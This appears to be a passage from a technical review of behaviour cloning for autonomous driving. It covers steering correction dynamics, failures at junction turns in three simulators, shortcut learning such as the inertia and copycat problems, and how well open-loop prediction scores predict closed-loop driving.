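where a prime means the rate of change over time, $\kappa$ is the curvature the car drives and $\kappa_{\text{path}}$ the curvature of the path. Suppose that close to the path the policy steers according to

$$\kappa = \kappa_{\text{path}} - k_1 e - k_2\psi + \delta.$$

Here $k_1$ is the policy's response to each metre of offset, $k_2$ its response to each radian of heading error, and $\delta$ a constant error. Since $\psi = e'/v$, the three equations combine into

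$$e'' + v\,k_2\,e' + v^2 k_1\,e = v^2\delta.$$

A weight on a spring follows the same equation. The response to offset acts as the spring, the response to heading error as the damping, and the steering error as a steady push. If $k_1$ and $k_2$ are both positive, the car settles at an offset of $\delta/k_1$. The table shows what happens at 10 m/s with the same steering error of 0.001 per metre.

| Policy's response | $k_1$ (per m²) | $k_2$ (per m) | Result |
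|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0 | reaches 0.8 m after 4 s |
| to heading only | 0 | 0.2 | drifts at 5 cm/s, reaches 0.8 m after 16.5 s |
| weak, to both | 0.001 | 0.063 | heads for 1 m, passes 0.8 m after 9.5 s |
| stronger, to both | 0.01 | 0.2 | settles at 0.1 m |

A policy that corrects the car's heading but ignores its offset from the lane centre looks stable for several seconds, then leaves the lane. Even a policy that corrects both can leave the lane if it responds too weakly to offset. A single 2° heading error with no lasting steering error is easier to handle, taking the car at most 13 cm off centre with the stronger response to offset and 41 cm with the weak one.

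The policy in the three-decision example turned further left as it drifted left. This is a steering response with the wrong sign, so the offset grows exponentially until the small-angle equations stop applying.

In a real policy, $k_1$ and $k_2$ vary with the road and the image. The policy also responds with a delay, which weakens the damping. The equation still helps identify which part of a correction is missing.

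### Why well-centred driving reveals little about correction

Behaviour cloning has to learn both responses from recordings. When the driver is exactly on the path, $e$ and $\psi$ are zero and the steering is the same for every $k_1$ and $k_2$. Close to the path, the two correction terms are small compared with the ordinary variation in human steering. If offset and heading error vary independently, a straight-line fit to $n$ independent examples estimates $k_1$ with a variance of about

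$$\frac{\sigma^2}{n\,\mathrm{Var}(e)},$$

where $\sigma$ is the size of the steering variation that the fit can't explain. Halving the spread of the offsets therefore quadruples the number of examples needed.

Human drivers vary their lane position only a little. In *Fit for purpose of on-the-road driving and simulated driving*, Koopmans, Doll and colleagues (2023) measured 24 experienced drivers on a Dutch two-lane highway at 95 km/h. After a good night's sleep, the standard deviation of their lane position was 21–22 cm, excluding lane changes. If positions follow a bell curve, a driver is 0.8 m or more from their usual position less than 1/3,000 of the time. Recordings that include lane changes contain many larger offsets, but at those offsets the driver keeps moving away from the old lane centre.

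The training loss also depends very little on how the policy responds to being off centre. Suppose the recorded car is 20 cm off centre and the driver returns to the middle within 4 s. A plan that ignores the offset ends only 20 cm from the driver's path, while a plan that gets the speed wrong by 0.5 m/s ends 2 m away. In addition, a driver 10 cm off centre on a straight road will most likely keep going straight, so an accurate copy of that driver hardly responds to small offsets either. The driver can start correcting at 40 cm, but the policy may have seen too few examples of that correction to do the same.

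Control engineers say training data need *persistent excitation*, meaning enough variation to reveal how the system and its controller respond. Partly for this reason, *DART* (2017) proposed disturbing the demonstrator's controls during recording, as Zhang and colleagues did in their later analysis.

Still, a cloned policy sometimes recovers better than its training data would suggest. *Imitation Learning for Autonomous Driving in CARLA* (2026) describes one that left the lane, or even the road, then steered back and continued along its route. The training set contained no recovery demonstrations, although each recording started with an offset of up to 25 cm and a heading error of up to 3°. The paper calls this a qualitative observation and doesn't explain it. It proposes measuring recovery by starting the car at chosen offsets and headings, then counting how often it gets within 0.5 m and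 5° of the lane in five seconds and stays there for one second. This test would come close to measuring $k_1$ and $k_2$ directly.

### 269 turns in three simulators

The most detailed evidence on heading errors comes from *LaWanle*, in which Gao and colleagues tested whether driving models can make an ordinary turn of about 90°. They used every such turn in three simulators built from real recordings: 57 from AlpaSim, 113 from Odyssey and 99 from HUGSIM. They scored each turn from 20 m before the junction to 5 m past it. On HUGSIM they drove every turn from eight starts: one 25 m before the junction, six variants of that start with the position shifted by 0.5 m, the heading rotated by 3° or the speed changed by 1 m/s in either direction, and one 40 m before the junction.

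A turn failed if the car left the drivable area, caused a collision, didn't take the turn, stalled or never reached the junction. Crossing a lane marking or running a red light didn't count as a failure. The researchers left out turns that ended for reasons unrelated to turning, such as a collision that another vehicle caused.

The researchers tested seven models, six of them already released. UniAD combines modules for perception, prediction and planning. AutoVLA and NVIDIA's Alpamayo 1.5 are language models that also take in camera images. DrivoR scores 64 candidate plans and picks one, WA-JEPA plans using a learned prediction of the scene's future, and py123d_garage outputs a path directly. The researchers trained the seventh model themselves from openpilot's lane-keeping model.

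| Model | NAVSIM score | AlpaSim turns passed | Odyssey turns passed | HUGSIM starts passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UniAD | 83.4 | 4% | 9% | 57% |
| AutoVLA | 89.5 | 19% | 13% | 42% |
| DrivoR | 93.7 | 13% | 38% | 54% |
| WA-JEPA | 91.7 | 9% | 33% | 68% |
| Alpamayo 1.5 | none | 66% | 28% | 42% |
| py123d_garage | 88.6 | 54% | 41% | 51% |
| Retrained openpilot | 88.5 | 76% | 56% | 47% |
| Recorded human drive | 94.6 | 100% | 89% | 88% |

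(The NAVSIM score for UniAD comes from a version trained on NAVSIM, which is not the version that drove the turns.)

The six released models passed 36% of the turns on average. Strict scoring alone does not explain these low pass rates. On the NAVSIM samples where the human was turning, 86–95% of the plans from AutoVLA, DrivoR, WA-JEPA and py123d_garage succeeded under a stricter rule than the simulators use. But about half of those samples start with the car already in the turn, and the models nearly always continue a turn that has begun.

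The human drives are replays, so they can't react to anything. On HUGSIM, all their failures are collisions with vehicles the simulator added to the scene. On Odyssey, a corner of the car passes the edge of the mapped road by less than 0.8 m. The replays show that a car can physically make these turns, but not how well a person would drive them in the simulator.

Five of the seven models had a simulator that their developers had trained them on or reported results for. Each of these five did best on that simulator, with an average pass rate of 64%, compared with 36% on the other two simulators. Some of the failures on the other simulators may therefore come from unfamiliar images, camera positions or route information.

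### Leaving the road, missing the turn and stalling

Among the six released models, leaving the road ended 38% of the failed turns on AlpaSim, 39% on Odyssey and 48% on HUGSIM. Collisions that the model caused with other vehicles ended only about one in ten. On Odyssey, the released models never reached 16–40% of the turns, mostly because the simulator had already stopped the drive when the car left the route.

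A missed turn is a different problem from a growing heading error. WA-JEPA and DrivoR often drove straight on where they should have turned. When Gao and colleagues changed WA-JEPA's command from left to right at a T-junction, the end of its planned path moved by less than 1°. The images in its training data nearly always showed which way the car would go, so the model could predict the path without using the command.

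DrivoR responded to the command mainly at low speed, probably because the human drivers in its data had already slowed down for their turns. On HUGSIM, it reached the junctions it missed at a median of 8.6 m/s. When the researchers set its speed input to 2 m/s, it turned on 63 of 110 missed turns and passed 33. The covariate shift here is in speed, while the car is still on its correct line. Alpamayo 1.5's most common problem on HUGSIM was stalling.

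Errors also occur on straight road, but most models steer back and keep the car under control. DrivoR, WA-JEPA, py123d_garage and the retrained openpilot model completed 87–91% of straight stretches on Odyssey that were as long as a typical turn, but passed only 33–56% of the turns. UniAD and AutoVLA completed only 54% and 67% of the straight stretches.

### Where good and bad attempts separate

Each model passed from some starting points and failed from others on 23–41% of the HUGSIM turns, except AutoVLA, which did so on 69%. In most cases the failing drives didn't stand out well before the junction, though they should have if the errors had simply grown from the start.

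The models had removed the heading and speed changes by 10 m before the junction, but they corrected the sideways shift more slowly, and between a fifth and two thirds of the 0.5 m was left at the junction entry. If we set $k_2 = 2\sqrt{k_1}$ in the equation above, so that the car returns to the path without swinging past it, the remaining shift corresponds to a $k_1$ between 0.002 and 0.015. This is a rough estimate, but it falls in the same range as the worked example and is consistent with models that can usually stay in a straight lane.

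Ten metres before the junction, four in five starts had a heading within 2° of the successful starts for the same turn, but two in five of these still failed. The researchers then paired failed starts with successful starts of the same turn. Before the junction, the failing car had the larger heading error in 42–63% of pairs, which is close to chance. Five metres into the junction, it had the larger error in 82% of pairs.

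The successful cars were also off the human's path at the entry, typically by 0.27–0.65 m in position and 2–6° in heading, depending on the model. So the models can handle some deviation. The comparison alone doesn't prove that the heading error causes the failure, because a car that is about to leave the road will already be pointing the wrong way.

### Rotating the car and correcting its plans

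To test whether heading errors cause failures, Gao and colleagues rotated the car in place at the junction entry on turns that a model normally passed. They rotated it towards the inside or the outside of the turn, then let the model continue. As a control, they shifted the car sideways by 5 cm instead. The table shows how many of these turns then failed.

| Change at the entry | py123d_garage, AlpaSim | Retrained openpilot, AlpaSim | WA-JEPA, HUGSIM |
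|---|---|---|---|
| 5 cm sideways | 0 of 34 | 1 of 54 | 0 of 88 |
| 2° inwards | 1 of 17 | 1 of 27 | 0 of 44 |
| 4° inwards | 3 of 17 | 5 of 27 | 0 of 44 |
| 6° inwards | 4 of 17 | 6 of 27 | 0 of 44 |
| 4° outwards | 0 of 17 | 0 of 26 | 14 of 44 |

The models usually handled a 2° heading error, but a 4° error in the wrong direction made each of them fail between about a fifth and a third of the turns. The sideways control shows that the slightest change isn't enough to make the models fail these turns. It doesn't show that heading matters more than position, because a car with a 4° heading error moves 5 cm sideways within the first metre.

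In a related test, the researchers replaced the model's plan for half a second with one that pointed too far into the turn. This left the car 3–6° off in heading but at most 10 cm out of position. py123d_garage then failed 6 of 16 turns, and the retrained openpilot model failed 11 of 27. When these two models regained control, none of their first plans steered back.

After rotating the car 4° inward, the researchers withheld the models' new plans for up to a second, so the car followed its old path, which had rotated with it. This caused almost no extra failures and rescued some turns, so delay did not explain the failures. On straight road, the same delay made the retrained openpilot model fail up to 4 of 21 times. Its new plans helped correct the heading there, but apparently not inside a junction.

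In the opposite experiment, the researchers took turns that had failed and rotated each plan to compensate for the car's heading error relative to the human's path. The typical rotation was 0.7° on AlpaSim and 1.8° on Odyssey. Rotating the plan this way amounts to increasing $k_2$ in the equation. It rescued 7 of 10 turns for py123d_garage and 9 of 19 for the retrained openpilot model on AlpaSim, as well as 20 of 42 turns on Odyssey where three models had run wide. Rotations of the same size in a random direction rescued only 0, 2 and 1 of these turns, respectively. Correcting the car's offset as well did not improve the results further.

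Half of these failed turns therefore needed only a small heading correction, applied repeatedly in the right direction. The method can't fix the problem in practice because it relies on the human's path, which no model has while driving. It also doesn't explain the other half of the failures.

### No single mechanism

In the failed turns, the car was typically 0.23–0.52 m from the human's path when it first planned wrongly, closer than the 0.81–0.86 m typical of clean turns. Distance from the human's path therefore didn't cause the bad plans, although the car's heading or recent motion could still have been unusual. This doesn't completely fit the usual account of compounding error, in which a car first drifts into unfamiliar positions and then starts to plan badly.

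Gao and colleagues tested several other explanations on small sets of turns. Giving the turn command earlier, using a more accurate route and replanning more often rescued at most two more turns than a control change of similar size. Plans from rendered images were wrong about as often as plans from real images. The team could not rule out entry speed. Limiting the retrained openpilot model to the human's speed rescued 5 of 17 failed turns on Odyssey, compared with 1 of 20 for the control, but the car still left its route lanes in four of those five turns.

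They found no single mechanism behind the failures. They rotated the car for only three models, and the direction that caused failures differed between them. The failures also depend on the controller that turns a plan into steering. On Odyssey, replacing it with one similar to AlpaSim's changed the side on which the retrained openpilot model failed. The new controller carried out about 22% of a planned correction in half a second, compared with 8% for the old one. With the new controller, the model passed some turns where the car had run wide, but it passed only 6 of 12 turns that it had previously driven cleanly, so a more responsive controller does not always help. $k_1$ and $k_2$ therefore describe the policy, controller and car together.

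The HUGSIM results also cover few locations, with 99 turns at 22 places. Only 4 of the 21 comparisons between models show a clear difference.

### Training a lane-keeping model to turn

The researchers built their model from the version of openpilot's driving model released in September 2026, which is not designed for turns at junctions. They left the part that processes images unchanged and trained the layers after it, which contain 5% of the parameters. The original model passed 19% of the AlpaSim turns. Training on recorded human driving, with about a tenth of the examples seen from shifted positions, raised this to 51%.

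The next stage used DAgger. The expert, a program with access to the map, supplied a path back to the lane. This stage also added examples that penalised plans for leaving the road or coming too close to other road users, and a layer of ordinary code to control speed. The pass rate on AlpaSim rose to 76%. Over both stages, the pass rate rose from 11% to 56% on Odyssey and from 3% to 47% on HUGSIM.

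Gao and colleagues removed parts of the method to see which had helped. Without the labelled examples from the policy's own driving, the share of turns the policy passed fell by 9–15 percentage points on each simulator. Without the speed code, its overall AlpaSim score fell by 0.122 out of 1, but the share of turns it passed did not clearly change.

The examples from its own driving therefore helped, but better steering inside junctions wasn't the only reason. On Odyssey, most of the gain from the second stage came from reaching more junctions. On turns the policy reached both before and after that stage, it improved by only 2 points, too little to distinguish from zero. On the 46 Odyssey turns that every model reached, it passed 47% and came fifth. The policy had also trained on frames from 68 of the 100 Odyssey scenes. A comparison with the other scenes found no clear advantage from this,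 but it could only have detected a large one.

### A model that learned to undo a push

Since small heading errors seemed to cause many of the remaining failures, the researchers next trained the model on recovery data. They pushed the car off its line near and inside junctions and labelled the path back to it. The model got better at recovering from the pushes themselves. It drove 23 of 27 turns with an added push without incident, compared with 14 for a control trained equally long without the new data.

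But on turns without a push, it did no better than the control on any of the simulators, and on HUGSIM its pass rate was 17 percentage points lower.

One reason was that the model had learned to rely on its input route. Moving this route sideways by 1.75 m moved the plan by 38% of that distance, compared with 17% for the control. Odyssey's route can be metres outside the lane at corners. Of 12 Odyssey turns that the model had driven cleanly before this training, it drove only 2 cleanly afterwards, but 11 when given an accurate route.

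The researchers then shifted the route at random during training but kept the labels leading back to the true lane. After this training, the plan moved by only 18% of the route's shift, and the model still handled 21 of the 27 pushes. Two versions of this training, each repeated from three starting models, improved the Odyssey pass rate by 8 and 9 points.

Most of that gain probably came from the longer training. A control model trained for the same number of extra steps on the old data improved by 5 points, and none of the versions with a shifted route clearly beat it. The researchers ran this control for only one of the three starting models, and they chose the route changes after seeing the earlier method fail on Odyssey. The experiments also cover only one model whose image-processing layers stayed fixed, so they don't rule out that recovery data could help other models make turns.

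## Why accurate prediction of recorded driving does not ensure safe driving

The lane-keeping model came to rely on its input route because this was an easy way to reduce its training loss. This is an example of *shortcut learning*, in which a policy predicts the expert's actions from a cue that works in the recordings, without learning what the expert was reacting to. Some of these cues become unreliable as soon as the policy drives, because its own actions change them.

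### Copying the car's own speed

Suppose a human driver waits 30 seconds at a red light. At ten decisions a second, the recording contains 300 frames of a stationary car, and in 299 of them the correct action is to stay still. A policy that stays still whenever its speed is zero is therefore right in 99.7% of these frames without using the traffic light. When this policy drives, it stops at the light and its speed drops to zero. Staying still keeps its speed at zero, so the car remains stopped after the light turns green.

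*Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving* (Codevilla, Santana and colleagues, 2019) calls a stopped car's failure to start again the *inertia problem*. The researchers trained policies on 2 to 100 hours of driving by a program in the CARLA simulator. With more training data, a larger share of test drives failed because the car stood still for at least the last 8 seconds. Policies trained on 10 hours did best in most conditions. The researchers think the extra hours, all from one small town, mostly added more of the same ordinary driving.

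KE:SAI's *Learning to Drive in a Day* (2026) describes the same problem in a moving car. Recorded cars mostly keep their current speed, so a policy can predict well by keeping its own. When the car ahead slows down, the policy brakes late. It is then closer to that car than a human driver would be, and its recent history contains no braking, so it again tends to keep its speed. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) calls this the *copycat problem*, in which a policy that receives a history learns to repeat its previous action.

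*Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the best-known illustration. A dashboard light comes on when the driver brakes. A policy whose camera shows the dashboard can learn to brake when the light is on, but when the policy drives, the light stays off until something else applies the brakes. With the dashboard covered, the same network would have to learn when to brake from cues such as a pedestrian in the road.

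To test this, de Haan and colleagues added the previous action to the inputs of two control tasks and three Atari games. In Pong, the extra input reduced the error on held-out demonstrations but lowered the score when the policy played. They found the same pattern in an earlier driving experiment by Wang and colleagues in the video game *Grand Theft Auto V*. Adding the car's past positions as an input improved a policy's predictions of held-out driving (perplexity fell from 0.989 to 0.834), but the policy drove only about half as far and needed 2.9 interventions instead of 1.3. It also had more collisions, though the counts varied too widely to be strong evidence on their own.

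A policy needs to know its speed to decide whether to accelerate or brake, so removing the speed input is not a full solution. Codevilla and colleagues kept the input but trained the network to estimate the speed from the image as well, so that the image features would carry information about motion. In an unfamiliar town and weather, this raised the share of successful drives from 66% to 90% on empty roads, from 54% to 56% in regular traffic, and from 13% to 24% in dense traffic. Some cars still got stuck. Retraining the same model with different random seeds could change its success rate by up to 42%, so part of these gains may be due to chance.

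### Copying an expert with more information

In simulators, the expert is often a program, because a program can produce unlimited data. The program reads the exact position and speed of every road user from the simulator, while the policy receives only sensor data.

Suppose the expert program brakes for a pedestrian hidden behind a parked van. The policy's images show the van but no reason to brake. The best clue may be that the car has already begun to slow down, so the policy learns to brake when it is already braking. When the policy drives, nothing starts the braking, so when the pedestrian steps out, the policy has to react at a speed and distance missing from the expert's recordings.

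A similar problem arises when a policy copies a program that has exact measurements. A program that knows an oncoming car's exact speed can turn across its path with only a small gap. A policy that copies this turn but misjudges the speed may cause a crash.

Nguyen, Fauth and colleagues (2025), in *LEAD*, measured how much the expert's extra information matters. They changed the program so that it:

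- ignored road users outside the policy's camera view
- slowed down at night and in heavy rain
- braked for visible hazards nearby, not only for predicted collisions
- left more room when turning across oncoming traffic.

They then recorded the same amount of driving in the same places and trained the same policy, TransFuser v5, on the new data. Its driving score on Longest6 v2, a set of 36 CARLA routes of about 2 km each, rose from 22.5 to 34.1 out of 100. (The score is the share of the route completed, multiplied by a penalty for each infraction.)

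The changed program drove no better than the original (both scored 73), so the policy improved because the new demonstrations were easier to copy. But larger safety margins would help any policy that makes small errors, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of hidden information. It's also unclear whether the approach would work with human drivers, who notice things the cameras miss and can't be reprogrammed to ignore them.

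### Steering at route points instead of the road

TransFuser v5 also received a *target point*, a position on the route ahead. The expert follows the route, so steering straight toward the point usually gives a low training error.

Nguyen and colleagues found that the policy steered sharply towards the point and ignored the traffic, even when the point lay in an adjacent lane or inside an obstacle. When the point was far away or behind the car, as can happen in a roundabout, the planned path became incoherent, even in clear weather and light traffic.

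Errors can grow here because the car's speed no longer suits its steering. When the car has left its route, the target point lies at an angle not found in the recordings, and the policy turns hard towards it. TransFuser v5 predicted its speed without using the target point, so it could enter this turn at a speed meant for following the lane. The next input is then even less like ordinary driving.

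In TransFuser v5, the target point entered the network near the end, in a small module that refined the path and relied heavily on the point. The researchers removed this module and fed the point in earlier, alongside the scene features. They then supplied the previous, current and next target points to give the policy more of the route. The table shows the driving score after each change. Bench2Drive is a set of 220 CARLA routes, each about 150 m long.

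| Version | Longest6 v2 | Bench2Drive |
|---|---|---|
| TransFuser v5, original expert | 22.5 | 83.6 |
| + expert closer to what the policy can perceive | 34.1 | 84.9 |
| + target point enters earlier | 40.7 | 87.3 |
| + three target points | 42.1 | 89.3 |

The larger gains on the long routes don't prove that the changes reduced compounding error. The infraction penalties are multiplied together, so a long route magnifies a difference in infractions even when one error doesn't lead to the next.

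One kind of failure, straying from the route, became more common. The old policy tended to turn back towards the target point, which sometimes corrected its drift. The new version, TransFuser v6, has trouble returning after a large deviation because its training data contain only driving on the route, with small changes of viewpoint.

### Withholding the cues during training

KE:SAI's recipe of November 2026 deals with both the speed and the target points by introducing them late. The network trains on about 1,800 hours of public driving data in three stages:

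1. It learns to recognise the road and other road users, without either cue.
2. It learns to plan a path with the car's speed as an input, but still without target points.
3. It receives up to three target points while its image-processing layers stay fixed.

In the last stage, each of the three points is missing with 91% probability, so all three are missing in $0.91^3 \approx 75\%$ of the examples. In those examples, the policy still has to drive based on what it sees.

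Without target points, a fork in the road has more than one correct path. A policy trained with squared error would average the two branches and plan a path between them. KE:SAI therefore uses a diffusion planner, which can learn both branches and pick one. The policy also receives a camera frame from one second earlier, so speed isn't its only source of information about motion.

In KE:SAI's experiments, this order worked better than giving the planner target points from the start with the same amount of computation.

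### Causal confusion or covariate shift

Researchers disagree about what these failures have in common. De Haan and colleagues call the problem *causal confusion*, in which the policy relies on something that accompanies the expert's action instead of on its cause. To fix this, they trained one network that could work with any subset of its inputs, tried different subsets in the environment and kept the one that scored best. On two simple control tasks, this method identified the true causes within tens of attempts.

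Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2021), in *Feedback in Imitation Learning*, argue that this is ordinary covariate shift, which feedback makes worse. In de Haan and colleagues' experiments, the policy's inputs included everything that influenced the expert. With unlimited data covering every combination of inputs, behaviour cloning would learn the right rule, because the data would include cases where the brake light was on and the expert didn't brake. So the failures must come from limited data or a limited network. Spencer and colleagues used better optimisation and different networks to repeat published experiments in which cloning had done badly, and they got reasonable results.

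Cloning can fail even with unlimited data if the policy can't see what caused the driver's action, such as a pedestrian behind a van.

The distinction matters for choosing a remedy, but neither view has led to one that works for every shortcut. *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026) notes that each case has needed its own fix or burdensome help from the expert during training, as in DAgger. Nobody has shown that a fix for one case works for another.

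### When more data is enough

Spencer and colleagues divide imitation problems into three regimes. They call the middle one Goldilocks because its difficulty is supposed to be just right for studying real problems.

| Regime | Can the policy copy the expert exactly? | Do the recordings cover the states the policy reaches? | What is needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | yes | not required | more data and a large enough network |
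| Goldilocks | no | yes, though some are rare | a simulator and the existing recordings |
| Hard | no | no | expert labels in the policy's own states |

In the Goldilocks regime, no state is more than $C$ times as common in the policy's driving as in the expert's. An average error of $\varepsilon$ in the expert's states can therefore become at most $C\varepsilon$ in the policy's states. With the recoverability $u$ from the earlier bound, this gives

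$$J(\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + \min(TCu\varepsilon,\; T^2\varepsilon).$$

For a one-minute drive with $T = 600$, $u = 20$ and $\varepsilon = 0.001$, the extra cost is at most 120 if $C = 10$. If $C = 30$, this upper bound rises to 360, which equals the quadratic bound, and a larger $C$ does not raise it further.

To remove $C$, Spencer and colleagues proposed a family of methods called ALICE. One version runs the policy in a simulator to find which recorded states it reaches more often than the expert did, then gives those examples more weight in training. The expert labels nothing new. The bound becomes $Tu(\varepsilon + \gamma)$, where $\gamma$ is the error in the estimated weights. But $\varepsilon$ is now the error on the reweighted examples, which may be harder for the network to reduce. The method also can't help in states missing from the recordings, because there are no examples to reweight.

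The researchers had trouble finding a benchmark on which to show an improvement. With 25 demonstrations, plain cloning matched the expert's score of 500 on CartPole and scored 4,605 on HalfCheetah, compared with the expert's 4,487. They concluded that the standard benchmarks were in the easy regime, and only speculated that the Goldilocks regime is common in practice.

Whether reweighting helps probably depends on the driving situation. It could help with small drifts within the lane, which are common in human recordings, but those recordings contain almost no cars with two wheels on the verge. The inertia failures also show that any added data has to be more varied.

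### Planners that predict badly and drive well

Besides shortcuts, another reason for the gap between prediction and driving is that the usual measures of prediction error can penalise a safe plan more than a dangerous one. KE:SAI's *Making Progress Measurable* (2026) gives an example in which the recorded human drives at 100 km/h. A plan that stays in the lane at 70 km/h is safe but has an average displacement error of 18.75 m. A plan that keeps the human's speed but swerves 1.8 m off the road has an error of only 0.90 m.

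Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues (2023), in *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning*, found a similar conflict on nuPlan, a benchmark of 15 s simulations built from recorded traffic. Its planners receive an exact map and the exact positions of other road users instead of camera images. The researchers compared learned planners with the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), a formula more than twenty years old. IDM follows the centre line of the lane and sets the acceleration to

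$$\text{acceleration} = a\,\bigl[\,1 - (v/v_0)^{\delta} - (s^*/s)^2\,\bigr].$$

The car accelerates at up to $a$, eases off as its speed $v$ approaches the target $v_0$, and brakes when the gap $s$ to the car ahead falls below the safety margin $s^*$. The exponent $\delta$ sets how sharply it eases off. All scores in the table are out of 100.

| Planner | Open-loop | Closed-loop, others replay the log | Closed-loop, others react |
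|---|---|---|---|
| PDM-Open (learned) | 86 | 50 | 54 |
| PlanCNN (learned) | 64 | 73 | 72 |
| IDM (rules) | 38 | 76 | 77 |
| PDM-Closed (rules) | 42 | 93 | 92 |
| PDM-Hybrid (rules and learned) | 84 | 93 | 92 |
| Recorded human drive | 100 | 94 | 80 |

PDM-Open is a small network that receives only the lane's centre line and the car's own motion over the last two seconds. Although it receives no information about other road users, it had the best open-loop score of any planner in the comparison. In one closed-loop example, it was extrapolating its own errors after half a second and eventually left the road. Two results fit the copycat problem. PlanCNN, the best learned planner in closed loop, doesn't receive the car's own speed or past motion. In a version of PDM-Open without the centre line, adding past motion raised the open-loop score from 69 to 72 but lowered the closed-loop scores from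 about 50 to between 34 and 38.

PDM-Closed extends IDM by trying 15 plans at each step, one for each combination of five target speeds and three positions (the centre line and 1 m to either side). It simulates each plan for 4 s and picks the one that scores best on traffic rules, progress and comfort. If even that plan would lead to a collision within 2 s, the car makes an emergency stop.

PDM-Hybrid is the clearest example of how weakly an open-loop score can relate to driving. The nuPlan controller uses only the first 2 s of each plan, so Dauner and colleagues kept PDM-Closed's plan for those 2 s and used a network to adjust the rest. This doubled the open-loop score without changing how the car drove. The combined approach won the 2023 nuPlan challenge.

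*Towards learning-based planning* (2024), the paper on the nuPlan benchmark, warns that the reacting vehicles use a version of IDM similar to the planner's, which may favour IDM planners. That can't explain much of the gap, because IDM scored almost the same when the other vehicles replayed their recorded paths. PDM-Closed has a different advantage, because it picks its plans by criteria very close to the benchmark's scoring criteria. These results therefore don't show that rule-based planners drive better than learned policies in general, and they don't measure errors in camera-based perception.

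### How well open-loop scores predict closed-loop results

Correlations across many models are more general evidence than individual examples. *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models* (2018) compared steering errors on recorded data with success in reaching a destination in CARLA. *Scalable Offline Metrics for Autonomous Driving* (Aich, Kulkarni and Ohn-Bar, 2025) repeated the comparison on Longest6, which has longer routes and more complex traffic, but used the driving score instead of success in reaching a destination. The table gives the absolute value of each correlation.

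| Open-loop error | 2018, success rate | 2025, driving score |
|---|---|---|
| squared steering error | 0.39 | |
| absolute steering error | 0.61 | |
| wrong category: left, straight or right | 0.65 | 0.22 |
| error above a set fraction of the recorded steering | 0.64 | 0.56 |
| weighted by uncertainty | | 0.69 |

In the newer study, a straight-line fit to the left–straight–right measure, the best in 2018, explains only 5% of the variation in driving scores (the square of their correlation). The measure's earlier success probably depended on the simple roads in the 2018 tests. The choice of recorded data also matters, since in 2018 the errors measured on recordings with a single camera and no steering disturbances were the least informative about driving performance.

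Aich and colleagues proposed the uncertainty-weighted error to give more weight to difficult moments. They run the policy several times on each frame, randomly switching off parts of the network, and measure the variance $u$ of its outputs. The metric is

$$\text{UWE} = \sum_k \beta_k\, \mathbb{E}\left[u^{\gamma} L_k\right],$$

where each $L_k$ is an ordinary error, such as the absolute or squared error. The exponent $\gamma$ sets how strongly uncertainty counts, and the weights $\beta_k$ are tuned. Using several separately trained networks to estimate the uncertainty raised the correlation from 0.69 to 0.80.

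The metric worked about as well when one fixed model supplied the uncertainty for every policy, with correlations of 0.67 and 0.73 for two choices of that model. It therefore seems to work mainly by picking out difficult frames, not by detecting where a particular policy is uncertain.

Even a correlation of 0.69 leaves about half of the variation unexplained. Many of the study's 82 models were versions of the same policy, taken from different points in training or with parts of the network switched off, and comparing deliberately weakened models is easier than ranking good ones. Tuning the weights may have given the new metric a further advantage. In tests on small remote-controlled vehicles, the new metric had the highest correlations in short, controlled scenarios, but the plain action error predicted the driving score better on a longer outdoor route.

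Simulating the plan helps in some settings. According to a 2026 talk by Andreas Geiger, listed in KE:SAI's *Talks*, scores from both versions of NAVSIM correlate far better with closed-loop performance than open-loop errors do. But Aich and colleagues found that the original NAVSIM score predicted driving in CARLA less well than their own metric did. DrivoR also has a high NAVSIM score but does poorly on turns, so a correlation that is useful across models can be misleading for one of them.

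### Telling shortcuts from unfamiliar states

One way to identify a shortcut is to change only the suspected cue in a recorded frame. Gao and colleagues did this by moving the input route sideways. The plan moved too, and an unfamiliar position can't explain this because the car hadn't drifted. Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning*, used a related idea on two simple control tasks. They varied the starting state to find which inputs had no influence on the expert, then hid those inputs from the policy.

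The cue was probably a shortcut if a policy retrained without it predicts recorded driving less accurately but drives better, as in the *Grand Theft Auto V* experiment.

Researchers can test for unfamiliar states by moving the car while keeping the speed, route and other cues correct. TransFuser v6's difficulty in returning to its route is probably due to unfamiliar states. A scene can also be unfamiliar when the policy has made no driving error. Fail2Drive, a set of 100 paired CARLA routes that Geiger described in another 2026 talk, includes 30 objects and 70 scenarios that are new to the policies. Leading policies ignored some of the new obstacles, and some of their avoidance manoeuvres were memorised.

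How often a situation appeared in training also helps explain why a policy fails in it. Recordings of cars stopped at traffic lights include the moment after the light turns green and before the car moves, so a policy that stays stopped has failed in a familiar state, which suggests that it learned a shortcut. If a policy instead fails with two wheels on the verge, it may have had no examples to learn from.

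Many failures involve both a learned shortcut and a state that the recordings don't cover. For example, the speed shortcut makes the policy brake late, which takes it into such a state. A shortcut can also hide a policy's poor ability to recover. Steering toward target points sometimes brought TransFuser v5 back to its route, and weakening that tendency showed how little the policy had learned about recovering.

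## What long simulations show about collisions and road departures

If errors compound, a policy should fail more often per minute the longer it drives. Long simulations could show this directly, but most studies report only the total number of failures in a run, which rises with the length of the run even if errors don't compound. Simulated traffic is even harder to interpret, because one model drives every vehicle and the number of vehicles changes during the run.

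### Choosing the next half second

Many recent traffic models build motion from a fixed list of short movements, much as a language model builds text from a fixed list of word pieces. Xiao, Feng and Yan (2026), in *Long-term Traffic Simulation via Structured Autoregressive Modeling*, describe the procedure that their simulator, RosettaSim, shares with SMART, a widely used model from 2024:

1. Cut the recorded trajectories into pieces of 0.5 s and group similar pieces with a clustering algorithm. Each group becomes a *motion token*, for example "straight ahead at about 10 m/s".
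2. Train a network to predict which token comes closest to what each road user did next, given the map and everyone's recent motion. This is behaviour cloning with the log-loss.
3. To simulate, let the network assign each road user a probability for every token. Draw one token for each of them, move them all, and repeat.

An 8 s run takes 16 of these steps and a 60 s run takes 120. If $S_t$ is the scene at step $t$, $C$ the map and $s^i_{t+1}$ the next state of road user $i$, the probability of a particular next scene is

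$$p(S_{t+1} \mid S_t, C) = \prod_{i} p(s^i_{t+1} \mid S_t, C).$$

The product means that road users choose independently within a step. Two cars on either side of an empty lane can both start moving into it, and neither can respond to the other for half a second.

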